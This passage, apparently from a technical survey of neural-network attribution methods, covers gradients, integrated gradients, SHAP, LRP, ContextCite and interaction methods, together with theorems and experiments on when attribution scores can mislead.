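A LIME score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the copies. Sundararajan and colleagues note that LIME meets their requirement of implementation invariance because it uses only the network's outputs. But if all the copies lie in a region where the output is flat, LIME fails in the same way as the plain gradient. They also object to the amount of computation LIME needs for images, since the number of copies has to grow with the number of pixels.

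### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from a problem in game theory: how to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. Here the players are input features. A *coalition* S is a set of features that count as present, and v(S) is the network's output when only those features are present. The simplest way to define v(S) is to set all absent features to the baseline. With d features, the score of feature i is

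φᵢ = Σ over S without i of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of coalition S come before feature i. The second is what feature i adds when it joins S. The Shapley value is therefore the average of what feature i adds to the features before it, taken over all possible orderings.

For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), the inputs can change from their baseline values to their actual values in two orders. If x1 changes first, the output stays at min(1, 0) = 0, and x2 gets credit for the rise to 1 when it changes. In the other order, x1 gets the credit. The average is (1/2, 1/2), which adds up to the output.

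Calculating Shapley values exactly for d features requires the model's output for all 2ᵈ coalitions. That is about a million outputs for 20 features, and it is infeasible for the 10,000 pixels of a 100 × 100 image. In practice, SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, therefore estimates the values. One way is to sample random orderings of the features, which takes about d model runs per ordering. Another, KernelSHAP, samples coalitions and fits a linear model as LIME does, with weights chosen so that a fit to all coalitions would return the Shapley values exactly.

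Sampling makes the scores slightly random. In the example, each random ordering gives x1 either 0 or 1, so an average over 100 orderings has a standard error of 0.05. A larger sample reduces this error but doesn't help if the coalitions are unrealistic. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that mixtures of input and baseline could be so unlike the training data that they distort the attribution. According to Sarpong and Commey, the definition of v(S) is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley analysis. When features are correlated, different ways of filling in the absent ones give different scores.

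### Five methods on one function

At (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), five of the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Scores for (x1, x2) | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | How fast the output changes when the feature changes slightly |
| Gradient times input | (1, 0) | How far the output would fall if the current slope held all the way to 0 |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 0) | How much of the rise in the output comes from the feature as both features grow in proportion |
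| Occlusion | (1, 1) | How far the output falls if only this feature goes to 0 |
| Shapley value | (1/2, 1/2) | How much the feature adds on average when the features arrive in random order |

Suppose that a cake takes one bag of flour and one egg, and a baker has one bag and three eggs. The baker can make min(1, 3) = 1 cake. A little more flour would make a little more cake, but another egg would make no difference, so the gradient is (1, 0). Removing all the flour or all the eggs would leave no cake, so occlusion gives (1, 1). If the flour and the eggs belonged to two different people, the Shapley value would give each of them half the cake.

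All these scores correctly describe the same function, so disagreement between methods doesn't by itself show that one has failed. Sundararajan and colleagues, who favoured integrated gradients, called the choice between its answer and Shapley's "somewhat subjective". The purpose of the explanation can determine which method to use. For example, a baker who wants more cake should look at the gradient, but should use occlusion to decide whether to throw out the eggs.

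All five methods give networks A and B the same scores, because each method uses only the outputs or slopes of the function that both networks compute.

### The output of a language model

Attribution for a classifier usually explains a single logit, but a language model may write hundreds of tokens in response to one prompt. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) observes that methods which need no access to the model's internals usually assume a well-defined output, which generated text lacks. To explain one token, researchers can use its logit. For a longer text, they usually hold the response fixed and measure its probability.

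*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) reuses the model's original response instead of having the model write a new one each time part of the prompt is removed. The model writes a response to the full prompt. The researcher then removes part of the prompt, feeds the original response back in token by token, and records the probability that the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole response. To explain a single sentence, the researcher keeps everything before it fixed and multiplies only the probabilities of that sentence's tokens.

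Occlusion, LIME and the Shapley formula can score each altered prompt by the probability that the model repeats its original answer word for word. But if removing a passage leads the model to give the same answer in other words, this probability may still fall, and the passage gets credit for the phrasing.

The input features can also be larger than tokens. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* scores whole sentences of the prompt, on the grounds that a token is ambiguous outside its sentence. It estimates how consistent each prompt sentence is with a sentence of the output, so it works on closed models. The paper describes this as observational attribution, so a high score is a reason to investigate whether the sentence influenced the response but does not prove that it did.

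### Removing passages from the prompt

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapted LIME's approach to the documents that a language model reads before it responds. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the documents into sentences.
2. Delete a random subset of the sentences, keeping each with probability 1/2, and compute the probability p of the original response. Repeat this a few dozen times.
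3. Convert each p to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear fit better than p.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this number from which sentences were present. The weight of each sentence is its score.

The fit uses the LASSO, a form of regression that pushes most weights to exactly zero, so the method needs few runs of the model. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, ContextCite scored 98 sentences after 32 runs. In general, 32 measurements can't determine 98 weights, but they can be enough if only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this on summaries and answers by Llama-3-8B, and found that few sentences changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more when removed. Two sentences accounted for most of the Antarctica response, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects,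 so a linear model fitted well.

The ContextCite paper compared its method with leave-one-out (occlusion applied to sentences), attention weights, gradients and similarity of meaning, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. It measured how far the log-probability of a statement fell when the top-scoring sentences were removed, and how well the scores predicted the effect of removing random sets of sentences. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives on both measures. Attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so it is risky to use them instead. When the documents contained a prompt injection, a planted instruction meant to hijack the response, ContextCite gave it the highest score more than 95% of the time.

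A high score means that a sentence helped cause the response, not that it supports what the response asserts. If the model misreads a sentence and writes something false as a result, that sentence should score high. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that a passage can also support an answer and still score near zero if the model learned the fact in training, since removing the passage then changes little. They add that the usual tests can't detect this because they also work by removing passages.

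Trinh and colleagues compared the rankings of passages before and after fine-tuning a model on relevant material. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, with most of the weight on the top ranks. For LLaMA 3 8B, agreement was between 0.36 and 0.43 for the four methods they tried, including ContextCite. They count this as a fault, because a passage supports an answer whether or not the model has learned its content. But a method that measures the effect of removing a passage should give it a low score if the model no longer needs it. The comparison also bears on whether attributions describe the data or the model, because the rankings changed when the weights changed and the passages did not. Noise in the methods could also reorder the passages, so it is hard to say how much of the change reflects what the model learned.

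Leave-one-out is slow for long prompts because it needs a separate run for each token. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*. They allow a token to be removed by any fraction between 0 and 1, and expand the output as a Taylor series in these fractions. A backward pass gives the exact first-order term for every token. They estimate the higher-order terms from random combinations of tokens, then directly test the tokens whose estimates are least certain.

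If the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, a condition called stability, the number of runs needed depends on the permitted error δ but not on the length of the prompt. It grows in proportion to √log(1/δ)/δ, and Liaw and colleagues prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their measurements on Llama-3.2-1B were consistent with stability. However, stability doesn't hold for every way of making removal gradual, and there is no agreed standard for how to make it gradual.

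### Relevance through attention

LRP can score a whole prompt in one backward pass, but its standard rules don't suit the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer's attention layers let each token draw on others by computing a score for each pair of tokens, turning the scores into weights with softmax, and using the weights to add up lists of numbers called values. Achtibat and colleagues derived an LRP rule for each kind of step.

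AttnLRP splits relevance equally between an attention weight and the value it multiplies. This avoids the double counting that occurs with gradient times input and matches the Shapley value for a product with baseline 0.

For softmax, the rule is

Rᵢ = xᵢ × (R′ᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

where R′ is the relevance arriving from the layer above and sᵢ is softmax's i-th output. Softmax returns 1/N for each of N inputs even when they are all 0, so part of its output doesn't come from the inputs. The rule leaves that part unassigned, which means that the relevance is no longer fully conserved unless one counts the unassigned part. Transformers also contain normalisation layers, which rescale the activations. A direct linear approximation of these would lose about 99% of the relevance, so AttnLRP treats the scaling factor as a constant and passes the relevance through unchanged.

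To test the scores, Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens with a baseline value, once starting from the most relevant and once from the least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's confidence. For LLaMA 2-7b predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, AttnLRP scored 10.93, integrated gradients 4.05 and gradient times input 0.18. On film reviews, the scores were 2.50, 1.23 and 0.12. KernelSHAP required too much computation to run on the language models, but on an image transformer it scored 4.71 against AttnLRP's 6.19. The differences are large, but replacing tokens can produce text unlike anything in the model's training data, as Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge.

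A weakness of the equal split is that it can score the same function differently depending on the order of multiplication. A network can compute a · b · c by multiplying a and b first, or b and c first. Splitting relevance equally at each multiplication gives c half in the first case and a quarter in the second. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) finds that AttnLRP scores equivalent networks differently, and that its softmax rule makes the scores agree less well with leave-one-out.

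Other work has extended LRP or looked for alternatives to it. *Revisiting LRP* argues that earlier versions for transformers broke conservation because they ignored positional encoding, which represents the order of the tokens in the input. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches rules to individual operations instead of whole layers, so that a new architecture doesn't need its own set. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and Maliha (2026) combine second derivatives, the information lost when a token is masked, and a measure of influence between tokens across layers. They report better faithfulness and closer agreement with human annotations than existing methods. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) applies AttnLRP to find which parts of long prompts matter when language models design algorithms.

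### Interactions between features

One score per feature can't show that two features matter only together. For example, if switching a feature off sets it to 0, min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) outputs 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise. The best linear fit, with equal weights on all four cases, predicts 3/4 when both are on, and no choice of scores fits every case exactly. In text, "not" and "good" may combine in a similar way.

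A Fourier transform makes interactions explicit. If f(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, then each set of features T gets a coefficient

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) × Σ over S of (−1)^|S ∩ T| × f(S)

In the example, the coefficient is 1/4 for the empty set, −1/4 for x1 alone, −1/4 for x2 alone and 1/4 for the pair, so the interaction is as large in magnitude as either single effect. The coefficients also give the ordinary attributions. With two features, each feature's Shapley value is −2 times its coefficient, here 1/2.

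There are 2ⁿ coefficients, so computing them all is impossible for a long prompt. But only a few tend to be large, and Kang, Butler and colleagues, in *SPEX*, use techniques from signal processing to find those few. Their method handles about 1,000 input features, while earlier methods for interactions could handle only about 20. It predicted the model's outputs on altered prompts up to 20% better than methods with one score per feature. It needs only the model's outputs, so they could also apply it to GPT-4o mini, a closed model.

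The drawback is the number of runs, which Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, put at about 20,000 for finding interactions among up to five of 100 features. They noticed that when several features matter jointly, smaller groups of those features usually do too. On two tasks, more than 80% of the sets formed by dropping one feature from a large interaction were also among the largest interactions.

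Decision trees are good at learning patterns like this. ProxySPEX therefore masks random parts of the prompt, records the model's outputs, and trains a collection of trees to predict them. It then computes the trees' Fourier coefficients, which is much easier than computing the language model's, and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough in the two cases Butler and colleagues checked. ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX to reach the same accuracy.

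For 100 input features, the costs compare roughly as follows.

| Method | Runs of the model |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation, LRP | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 gradient calls |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 in its tests |
| Leave-one-out | 101 |
| ProxySPEX | 1,300 to 5,300 at the settings in its tests |
| Shapley value from 100 random orderings | 10,000 |
| SPEX | 20,000 |

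Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with a LASSO fit like ContextCite's on film reviews, two question-answering datasets and captioned images. They measured faithfulness as the share of variation in the model's output that an explanation predicted on held-out masked inputs. ProxySPEX did about 15% to 25% better on average, and kept improving with more runs after the LASSO levelled off. They left out SHAP because it had done much worse in earlier tests, sometimes worse than always predicting the average output. This measure of faithfulness suits the LASSO, which minimises the error on masked inputs, better than the Shapley value, whose scores must add up to a fixed total.

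The trees fit less well when an interaction among several words occurs without smaller interactions among some of the same words. The interactions that ProxySPEX finds may then come from the trees rather than the language model. A long list of interactions is also harder to read than one score per word.

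## What proofs show about models that share an attribution

Networks A and B both return the smaller of two numbers. At (1, 3), the gradient, integrated gradients and the Shapley value each give A the same scores as B, and they also do so at nearly every other input. Integrated gradients was designed to do this. Later proofs deal with the more awkward case of models that behave differently but get the same scores.

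### One function, many networks

The gradient has implementation invariance, which means that networks that compute the same function always get the same scores. Each entry in the gradient is the limit of the change in the output divided by the change in one input, as the input change approaches zero, so it depends only on the network's outputs. A and B always give the same output, so they have the same gradient wherever one exists. That gradient is (1, 0) where x1 is smaller and (0, 1) where x2 is smaller.

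Integrated gradients depends only on the input, the baseline and the gradients between them, so it is invariant too. With baseline (0, 0), it gives both networks the attributions (1, 0) at input (1, 3) and (0, 1) at input (3, 1).

Ties are the exception, because min(x1, x2) has no gradient where x1 = x2. Every point on the path from (0, 0) to (2, 2) is a tie, so integrated gradients is undefined for that path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the same example for max(x1, x2). Software still returns an answer because it usually sets the slope of a ReLU at 0 to 0. With that convention, integrated gradients at (2, 2) is (2, 0) for model A and (0, 2) for model B. The convention causes this difference, which disappears when one input is slightly larger than the other.

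Apart from ties, no one can tell from these scores which network produced them. Even integrated gradients for a million inputs would be the same for A and B. In any ReLU network, doubling the weights and bias that feed a hidden unit and halving the weights that lead out of it leaves the function unchanged, so every such network shares its attributions with infinitely many others. Scores for hidden units can be used to distinguish A from B, but they are not scores for input features.

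Sundararajan and colleagues proposed the axiom of implementation invariance because they did not want attributions to depend on how a network is implemented. They said the aim of attribution was to understand a network's input-output behaviour, and listed "the logic employed by the network" among the things they had not addressed. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend the axiom because, without it, scores might carry information about the architecture. Someone who wants to learn about the network's internal steps could see that as a reason to drop the axiom.

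An invariant method can still help an engineer find a fault in the architecture. In one case, it gave several atoms in a molecule identical scores. The architecture could only compute functions that treated those atoms alike, so the flaw was visible in the function.

### Why DeepLIFT and LRP can differ between equivalent networks

For the input (3, 1) and baseline (0, 0), DeepLIFT scores the features differently in the networks ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)), even though they compute the same function. Their outputs always match because the formulas inside the outer ReLU differ only when x1 is below 1, and then both networks output 0.

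In the first network, the input to the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1. Only the second half of that rise affects the output, so DeepLIFT uses a ratio of 1/2. x1 contributes +3 to the rise and x2 contributes −1, so the scores are (1.5, −0.5). In the second network, x1 first passes through its own ReLU, which removes the first unit of its increase and leaves +2. The input to the outer ReLU then rises from 0 to 1. All of that rise affects the output, so the ratio is 1 and the scores are (2, −1). The threshold of 1 halves both scores in the first network but reduces only x1's score in the second.

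Integrated gradients avoids this because it averages the output's gradient along the path (3α, α). For both networks, the output stays at 0 until α = 1/2 and then has the gradient (1, −1). The averages are 1/2 and −1/2, and multiplying them by the input changes of 3 and 1 gives (1.5, −0.5) in both cases.

DeepLIFT's ratios follow the chain rule along a single chain of units, because the intermediate changes cancel in the product. They can break it when a unit combines several inputs, because DeepLIFT then applies one ratio to all of them.

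LRP's result here depends on how it treats the constant −1, which is a bias. If every unit passes all its relevance to its inputs, LRP gives the same scores as DeepLIFT. Under the epsilon rule, which assigns part of the relevance to the bias, both networks get (3, −1), the same as gradient times input. Other LRP rules, such as AttnLRP's equal split, can break invariance even without biases.

The scores from a method without invariance respond to the implementation, but that doesn't necessarily make the method better for studying how a network works. A user who sees (2, −1) instead of (1.5, −0.5) can't tell whether the second network computes a different function or the same one in a different way.

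### Theorems about the best way to share credit

Implementation invariance on its own rules out very little. A method that gave every feature an equal share of the output would satisfy it. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted further axioms to narrow the choice, partly because they could not find an experiment that separated a fault in the method from a fault in the model or from the side effects of altering the data. Besides invariance and completeness, they required two properties:

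- *Linearity*: if a model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- *Dummy*: a feature that never affects the output gets a score of 0.

They claimed that only path methods satisfy all four. A path method adds up gradients along a route from baseline to input, and the route need not be straight. The claim rested on a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman about dividing a project's cost among people who demand different amounts of the project.

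*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that Friedman's theorem does not carry over to neural networks. In his cost-sharing setting, the cost never falls when someone demands more, and nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall as a feature rises, so an attribution method must allow negative scores, which also permits some odd methods.

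On the unit square, raising x1 never lowers F = x1 · x2, but an attribution computed along a path can give x1 a negative score and still satisfy all four axioms. This happens with baseline (0, 0), input (1, 1), and a path that runs right to (1, 0), up to (1, 1), left to (0, 1), down to (0, 0), and then right and up to (1, 1) again. F changes only on the right and top edges. The two trips up the right edge each add 1 to the score of x2, and the trip left along the top adds −1 to the score of x1. The resulting scores are (−1, 2), which add up to the output of 1.

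Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the theorem by adding an axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*, under which no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls as the features move from baseline to input. For functions without kinks, they proved that the methods satisfying this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over paths on which no feature reverses direction. They extended the result to networks with ReLUs, provided that the scores exist and the paths don't run along the kinks.

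The repaired theorem's axioms still allow more than one attribution method. Integrated gradients satisfies them, and so does the Shapley value, because it is an average over paths that change one feature at a time. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), the Shapley value gives (1/2, 1/2) and integrated gradients gives (1, 0). The axioms also require the choice of path to be independent of the network. Methods that adapt the path to the network, such as guided integrated gradients, can satisfy completeness but not linearity.

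Sundararajan and colleagues added a symmetry requirement to single out the straight-line path. If two features are interchangeable in the function and have equal values in both the input and the baseline, they must get equal scores. They claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that always meets this requirement. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn credit Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas with finding a gap in this claim. Symmetry applies only when the values are equal, so a method can follow the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others, and still satisfy symmetry.

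They fix this with an axiom called affine scale invariance, which requires that scores not depend on units. Converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjusting the model to match, should leave every score unchanged. This forces the path to keep the same shape for all inputs. A change of units can turn any baseline into all zeros, and any input that differs from it in every feature into all ones. Symmetry requires a straight path between those two points, and the path stays straight when the units change back.

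Even this result compares only single paths, so it does not exclude the Shapley value, which satisfies both symmetry and scale invariance. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn offer other sets of axioms that exclude it. One of them specifies how to divide credit for a product. For x1¹⁰⁰ · x2, with both features rising from 0 to 2, integrated gradients gives x1 100/101 of the credit because x1 occurs in the product 100 times and x2 once. The Shapley value gives each feature half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prefer the integrated gradients answer, but think it unlikely that any one method is best for all purposes.

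The uniqueness theorems therefore support integrated gradients only if one accepts their axioms. Those axioms all concern how to divide a function's output, so no theorem of this kind could make the scores depend on whether the network is A or B.

### One score, many functions

An attribution score is one number, but an output's response to a feature is a curve. The score may therefore describe the function poorly, even if we don't expect it to reflect the implementation. The following three functions each have a single feature t, with baseline 0 and input 1.

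| Function | Score | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|
| f: t | 1 | 1 |
| g: 3t up to t = 0.5, then 2 − t | 1 | −1 |
| k: 3t − 1 up to t = 0.5, then t | 2 | 1 |

With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. Every complete method therefore gives f and g the same attribution. If t is an applicant's scaled income and the output is a credit score, earning slightly more raises the credit score under f and lowers it under g. Conversely, f and k are identical from 0.5 upwards, but k gets twice the attribution because it behaves differently near the baseline.

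Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general theorem along these lines. They treat the use of an attribution as a statistical test. A user wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves by up to some distance δ and the others stay fixed. The user has two hypotheses, for instance that the output rises with the feature or that it falls, and a rule for choosing between them from the scores alone. Two quantities measure how good the rule is:

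- *Specificity* is the lowest probability, over all models for which the first hypothesis is true, that the rule keeps it.
- *Sensitivity* is the lowest probability, over all models for which the second hypothesis is true, that the rule rejects the first.

A user who ignores the scores and rejects the first hypothesis with probability 0.3 gets a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. Such guessing gives a total of 1 whatever the probability. The theorem is that no rule can get a total above 1 with any complete and linear method, which includes integrated gradients and SHAP. It needs only a weak form of linearity, which applies to models that add up separate functions of single features and requires each feature to get the score its own function would get.

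The theorem has two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around its current value, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside the range of δ. Second, the class of possible models must contain functions that behave in either of the two ways near the input and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions. Linear models can't, and the usual attributions give correct answers for them.

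The proof constructs two models that the scores can't distinguish:

1. Take a model whose output depends only on the feature in question and rises with it near the input.
2. Outside the range of δ, choose the linear pieces so that the average output over the baseline has any desired value. By linearity and completeness, the other features score 0 and this one gets the output at the input minus that average, so its score can be any number.
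3. Build a second model in the same way whose output falls near the input, and give it the same score.
4. The rule receives the same scores for both models, so it rejects the first hypothesis with the same probability p in each case. Specificity is then at most 1 − p and sensitivity at most p.

This result doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes to a feature, the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to that feature. The guarantee doesn't extend to larger changes, over which the function may curve.

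Completeness also makes the scores depend on the data. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant within each region where the function is linear, so within a region it depends only on the weights. Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret proved in 2019 that no complete method can depend only on the weights in this way. For example, the model 2x has a gradient of 2 for every input, but with baseline 0 a complete score has to equal the output, so it is 2 when x is 1 and 10 when x is 5. Two applicants can therefore get different scores for income from the same linear model simply because their incomes differ.

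A score of 0 is no safer to interpret. A function that rises as 2t up to t = 0.5 and then falls as 2 − 2t gets a score of 0 for the change from t = 0 to t = 1, although its slope at t = 1 is −2. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values near 0 as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. Their theorem does not strictly cover criteria that are either on or off, but the Shapley value of such a criterion is still an average over different combinations of criteria, so effects in opposite directions can cancel.

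### Whether the worst case is typical

Specificity and sensitivity are minimums over all the models in a class, so one problematic pair of models is enough to ruin both. Networks trained on real data may rarely contain such pairs. Bilodeau and colleagues note that the proof yields uncountably many of them, but an uncountable set can still have probability zero. They accept that training might add structure that makes the scores more informative, but their calculation and experiments suggest that it often doesn't.

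The calculation concerns the very simple models axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that the score at x = 1 has a different sign from the slope 25% to 50% of the time if the average of xⁿ over the baseline data is between 1/2 and 1. This is correct if the baseline data also average 0, but not for every baseline that meets the stated condition. For n = 2, the signs differ for about 31% of models if the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, but for only about 2% if it is always 0.8. A baseline close to the input makes the score behave more like the slope, so how often the signs differ across models depends on the baseline.

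The experiments used five tables of data, on wine, credit, chess, proteins and abalone, and three sets of small images. For each dataset, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks and computed attributions for 20 test examples per network. They then asked two questions about individual features:

- Recourse: does the output increase more, on average, if the feature goes up or if it goes down?
- Spurious features: does changing the feature move the output more than 80% of comparable changes do?

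The true answers came from running the network on 20 copies of each example, with the feature varied by up to 10% of its range in either direction.

SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Integrated gradients generally did worse with the data's average as the baseline than with every feature at its minimum, though both were often near chance. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on some tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to chance.

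The results on tabular data are the stronger evidence against SHAP and integrated gradients, because other methods could answer the same questions. The image results are harder to interpret because the questions concerned single pixels, which may have very little effect on the output, and people who look at an attribution map usually care about whole regions. Both questions also concern small changes to the input, whereas integrated gradients divides up the difference in output between the input and a baseline that may be far away. The experiments show that its attributions are a poor guide to what happens when a feature changes a little, but not that it divides this difference incorrectly.

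Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis, an engineer can change the watermark's pixels at random many times and see whether the output moves. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, enough queries will detect a real effect with a probability as close to 1 as the engineer likes, and with no false alarms. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that if each of ten pixels can vary by 5%, about 20,000 queries would detect an output change of more than 1% with over 90% probability. Integrated gradients usually needs at most 300 gradient calls, while the number of direct queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Direct queries also reveal only the function a model computes, so they would never distinguish A from B.

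### One dataset, many rankings

Retraining a model on the same data can produce a different function, and with it a different order of importance among the features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking can avoid this problem when features are correlated in a certain way. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. The theorem is not about scores for a single input. It concerns the overall importance of each feature in a model, such as the average size of its Shapley values over a dataset. A ranking of the features can have three desirable properties:

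- It is *faithful* to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever that feature is more important in the model.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model in the class.
- It is *complete* if it orders every pair of features, with no ties. This has nothing to do with scores that add up to the output.

The theorem assumes what the paper calls the Rashomon property. For any two features in a correlated group, the class must contain one model in which the first is more important and another in which the second is. For example, if the columns x1 and x2 are almost identical, the models 2 · x1 and 2 · x2 make almost the same predictions, but each relies entirely on a different feature. A ranking that always puts the same feature first is therefore unfaithful to one of the two models. The rest of the proof is no harder, and the Lean version needs no further assumptions.

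The argument therefore depends mainly on the Rashomon property. Caraker and colleagues prove that this property holds if swapping the two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged and the class contains the swapped version of every model. Swapping the inputs of a model that treats the two features unequally then produces an equally accurate model with the two importances exchanged. Real features are rarely this interchangeable. Caraker and colleagues also argue that ordinary training with random seeds will produce both orders of importance, but they acknowledge that one step of this argument is informal.

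Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models based on decision trees on measurements of breast tumours. Their results suggest that correlation alone isn't enough to make two features swap places often in the importance ranking. A perimeter measurement and an area measurement with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons between models, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped places in only 2%.

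SHAP's feature rankings were less stable for neural networks than for tree models. Across 20 networks trained on the same measurements, 87% of feature pairs changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons, against 37% for the tree models. Some of this instability comes from SHAP itself, which estimates Shapley values by sampling. When Caraker and colleagues repeated the estimate on one fixed network, 11% of pairs were that unstable, so most of the variation came from differences between networks. The 37% for trees partly reflects changes in the test data, and it fell to 23% when every model had the same training and test sets.

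The attributions may still be correct despite these results. If two networks rely on different columns, faithful rankings should differ, and this difference is evidence that the scores depend on the model as well as the data. Caraker and colleagues agree that SHAP correctly describes each model. They propose averaging the importances over 25 or more models and reporting a tie where features are interchangeable. This gives a stable account of what the training procedure tends to produce from the data. But a bank normally deploys only one of those models, and that model may rely almost entirely on a feature that the average reports as tied with another.

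## Why attribution maps can resemble the image and the training data

Networks that compute the same function have the same gradient. But attribution methods usually explain a logit, not the probabilities that a classifier's users see. Two classifiers can give identical probabilities with different logits, so their attribution maps can differ for reasons unrelated to how they classify.

### A shift that softmax ignores

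Suppose a classifier has two inputs and two classes, with logits x1 and 0. Adding 100 · x2 to both logits makes the probability of the first class

e^(x1 + 100·x2) / (e^(x1 + 100·x2) + e^(100·x2))

The factor e^(100·x2) cancels and leaves e^x1 / (e^x1 + 1), the same as before. But the gradient of the first logit changes from (1, 0) to (1, 100). A map of that logit would rank x2 far above x1, although x2 has no effect on the classification. Implementation invariance doesn't prevent this, because the old and new logits are different functions.

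Adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it can change attribution maps computed from the logits. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, showed this with Grad-CAM on VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They summed the activations in the top-left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. The Grad-CAM maps for a football, a maze and a dog all moved to the top-left corner, while maps computed from the probabilities did not move.

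Further training would not remove such a shift, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities and its derivative with respect to the shift is therefore zero. For this reason, Lerma and Lucas think the problem could arise by accident as well as through sabotage. They contrast it with a network that recognises horses by a watermark. A map that highlights the watermark reveals a fault in the network, whereas the map that highlights the corner reflects a part of the logit that softmax discards.

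The remedy is to explain a quantity that the shift can't change, such as a probability or the difference between two logits. In the example, the difference is x1 again, with gradient (1, 0). A probability, however, flattens out when the classifier is confident. At x1 = 10 it is 0.99995, and its slope is about 0.00005. A difference between logits avoids this, but someone has to choose the second class, and the map for "dog rather than cat" may not match the one for "dog rather than wolf".

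Simonyan and colleagues preferred the logit because a probability can rise just because other classes lose support. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, which weakens that argument. With logits of 3 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", lowering the cat logit to 0 gives the same probabilities as raising the dog logit to 4, so the probabilities don't show whether there is more evidence for a dog or less evidence for a cat.

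Even a quantity unaffected by the shift can have an uninformative gradient. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) consider adding a small, high-frequency ripple, ε · sin(m · x), to the training loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 100,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by 100. The gradient is still correct, but it mostly reflects ripples too small to affect a decision.

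### A model of the data inside the classifier

Since training leaves the shared part of the logits free, one might expect their gradients to look arbitrary. In practice they often highlight the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a classifier's logits also define a density model, which assigns every image a measure of how likely it is to occur. For an image x and a class i with logit fᵢ, let

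p(x, i) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Dividing by the sum over all classes gives the probability of class i for a given image:

p(i | x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

This is exactly softmax, so the density model is consistent with the classifier's probabilities. If all classes are equally common, the density of images within class i is proportional to exp(fᵢ(x)). Taking the logarithm and differentiating removes the constants:

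∂ log p(x | i)/∂x = ∂fᵢ/∂x

The gradient of the "dog" logit therefore points towards images that the density model rates as more typical of dogs. That need not be the direction that makes "dog" more probable than "cat". Rearranging the softmax formula separates the two:

fᵢ(x) = log p(i | x) + log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

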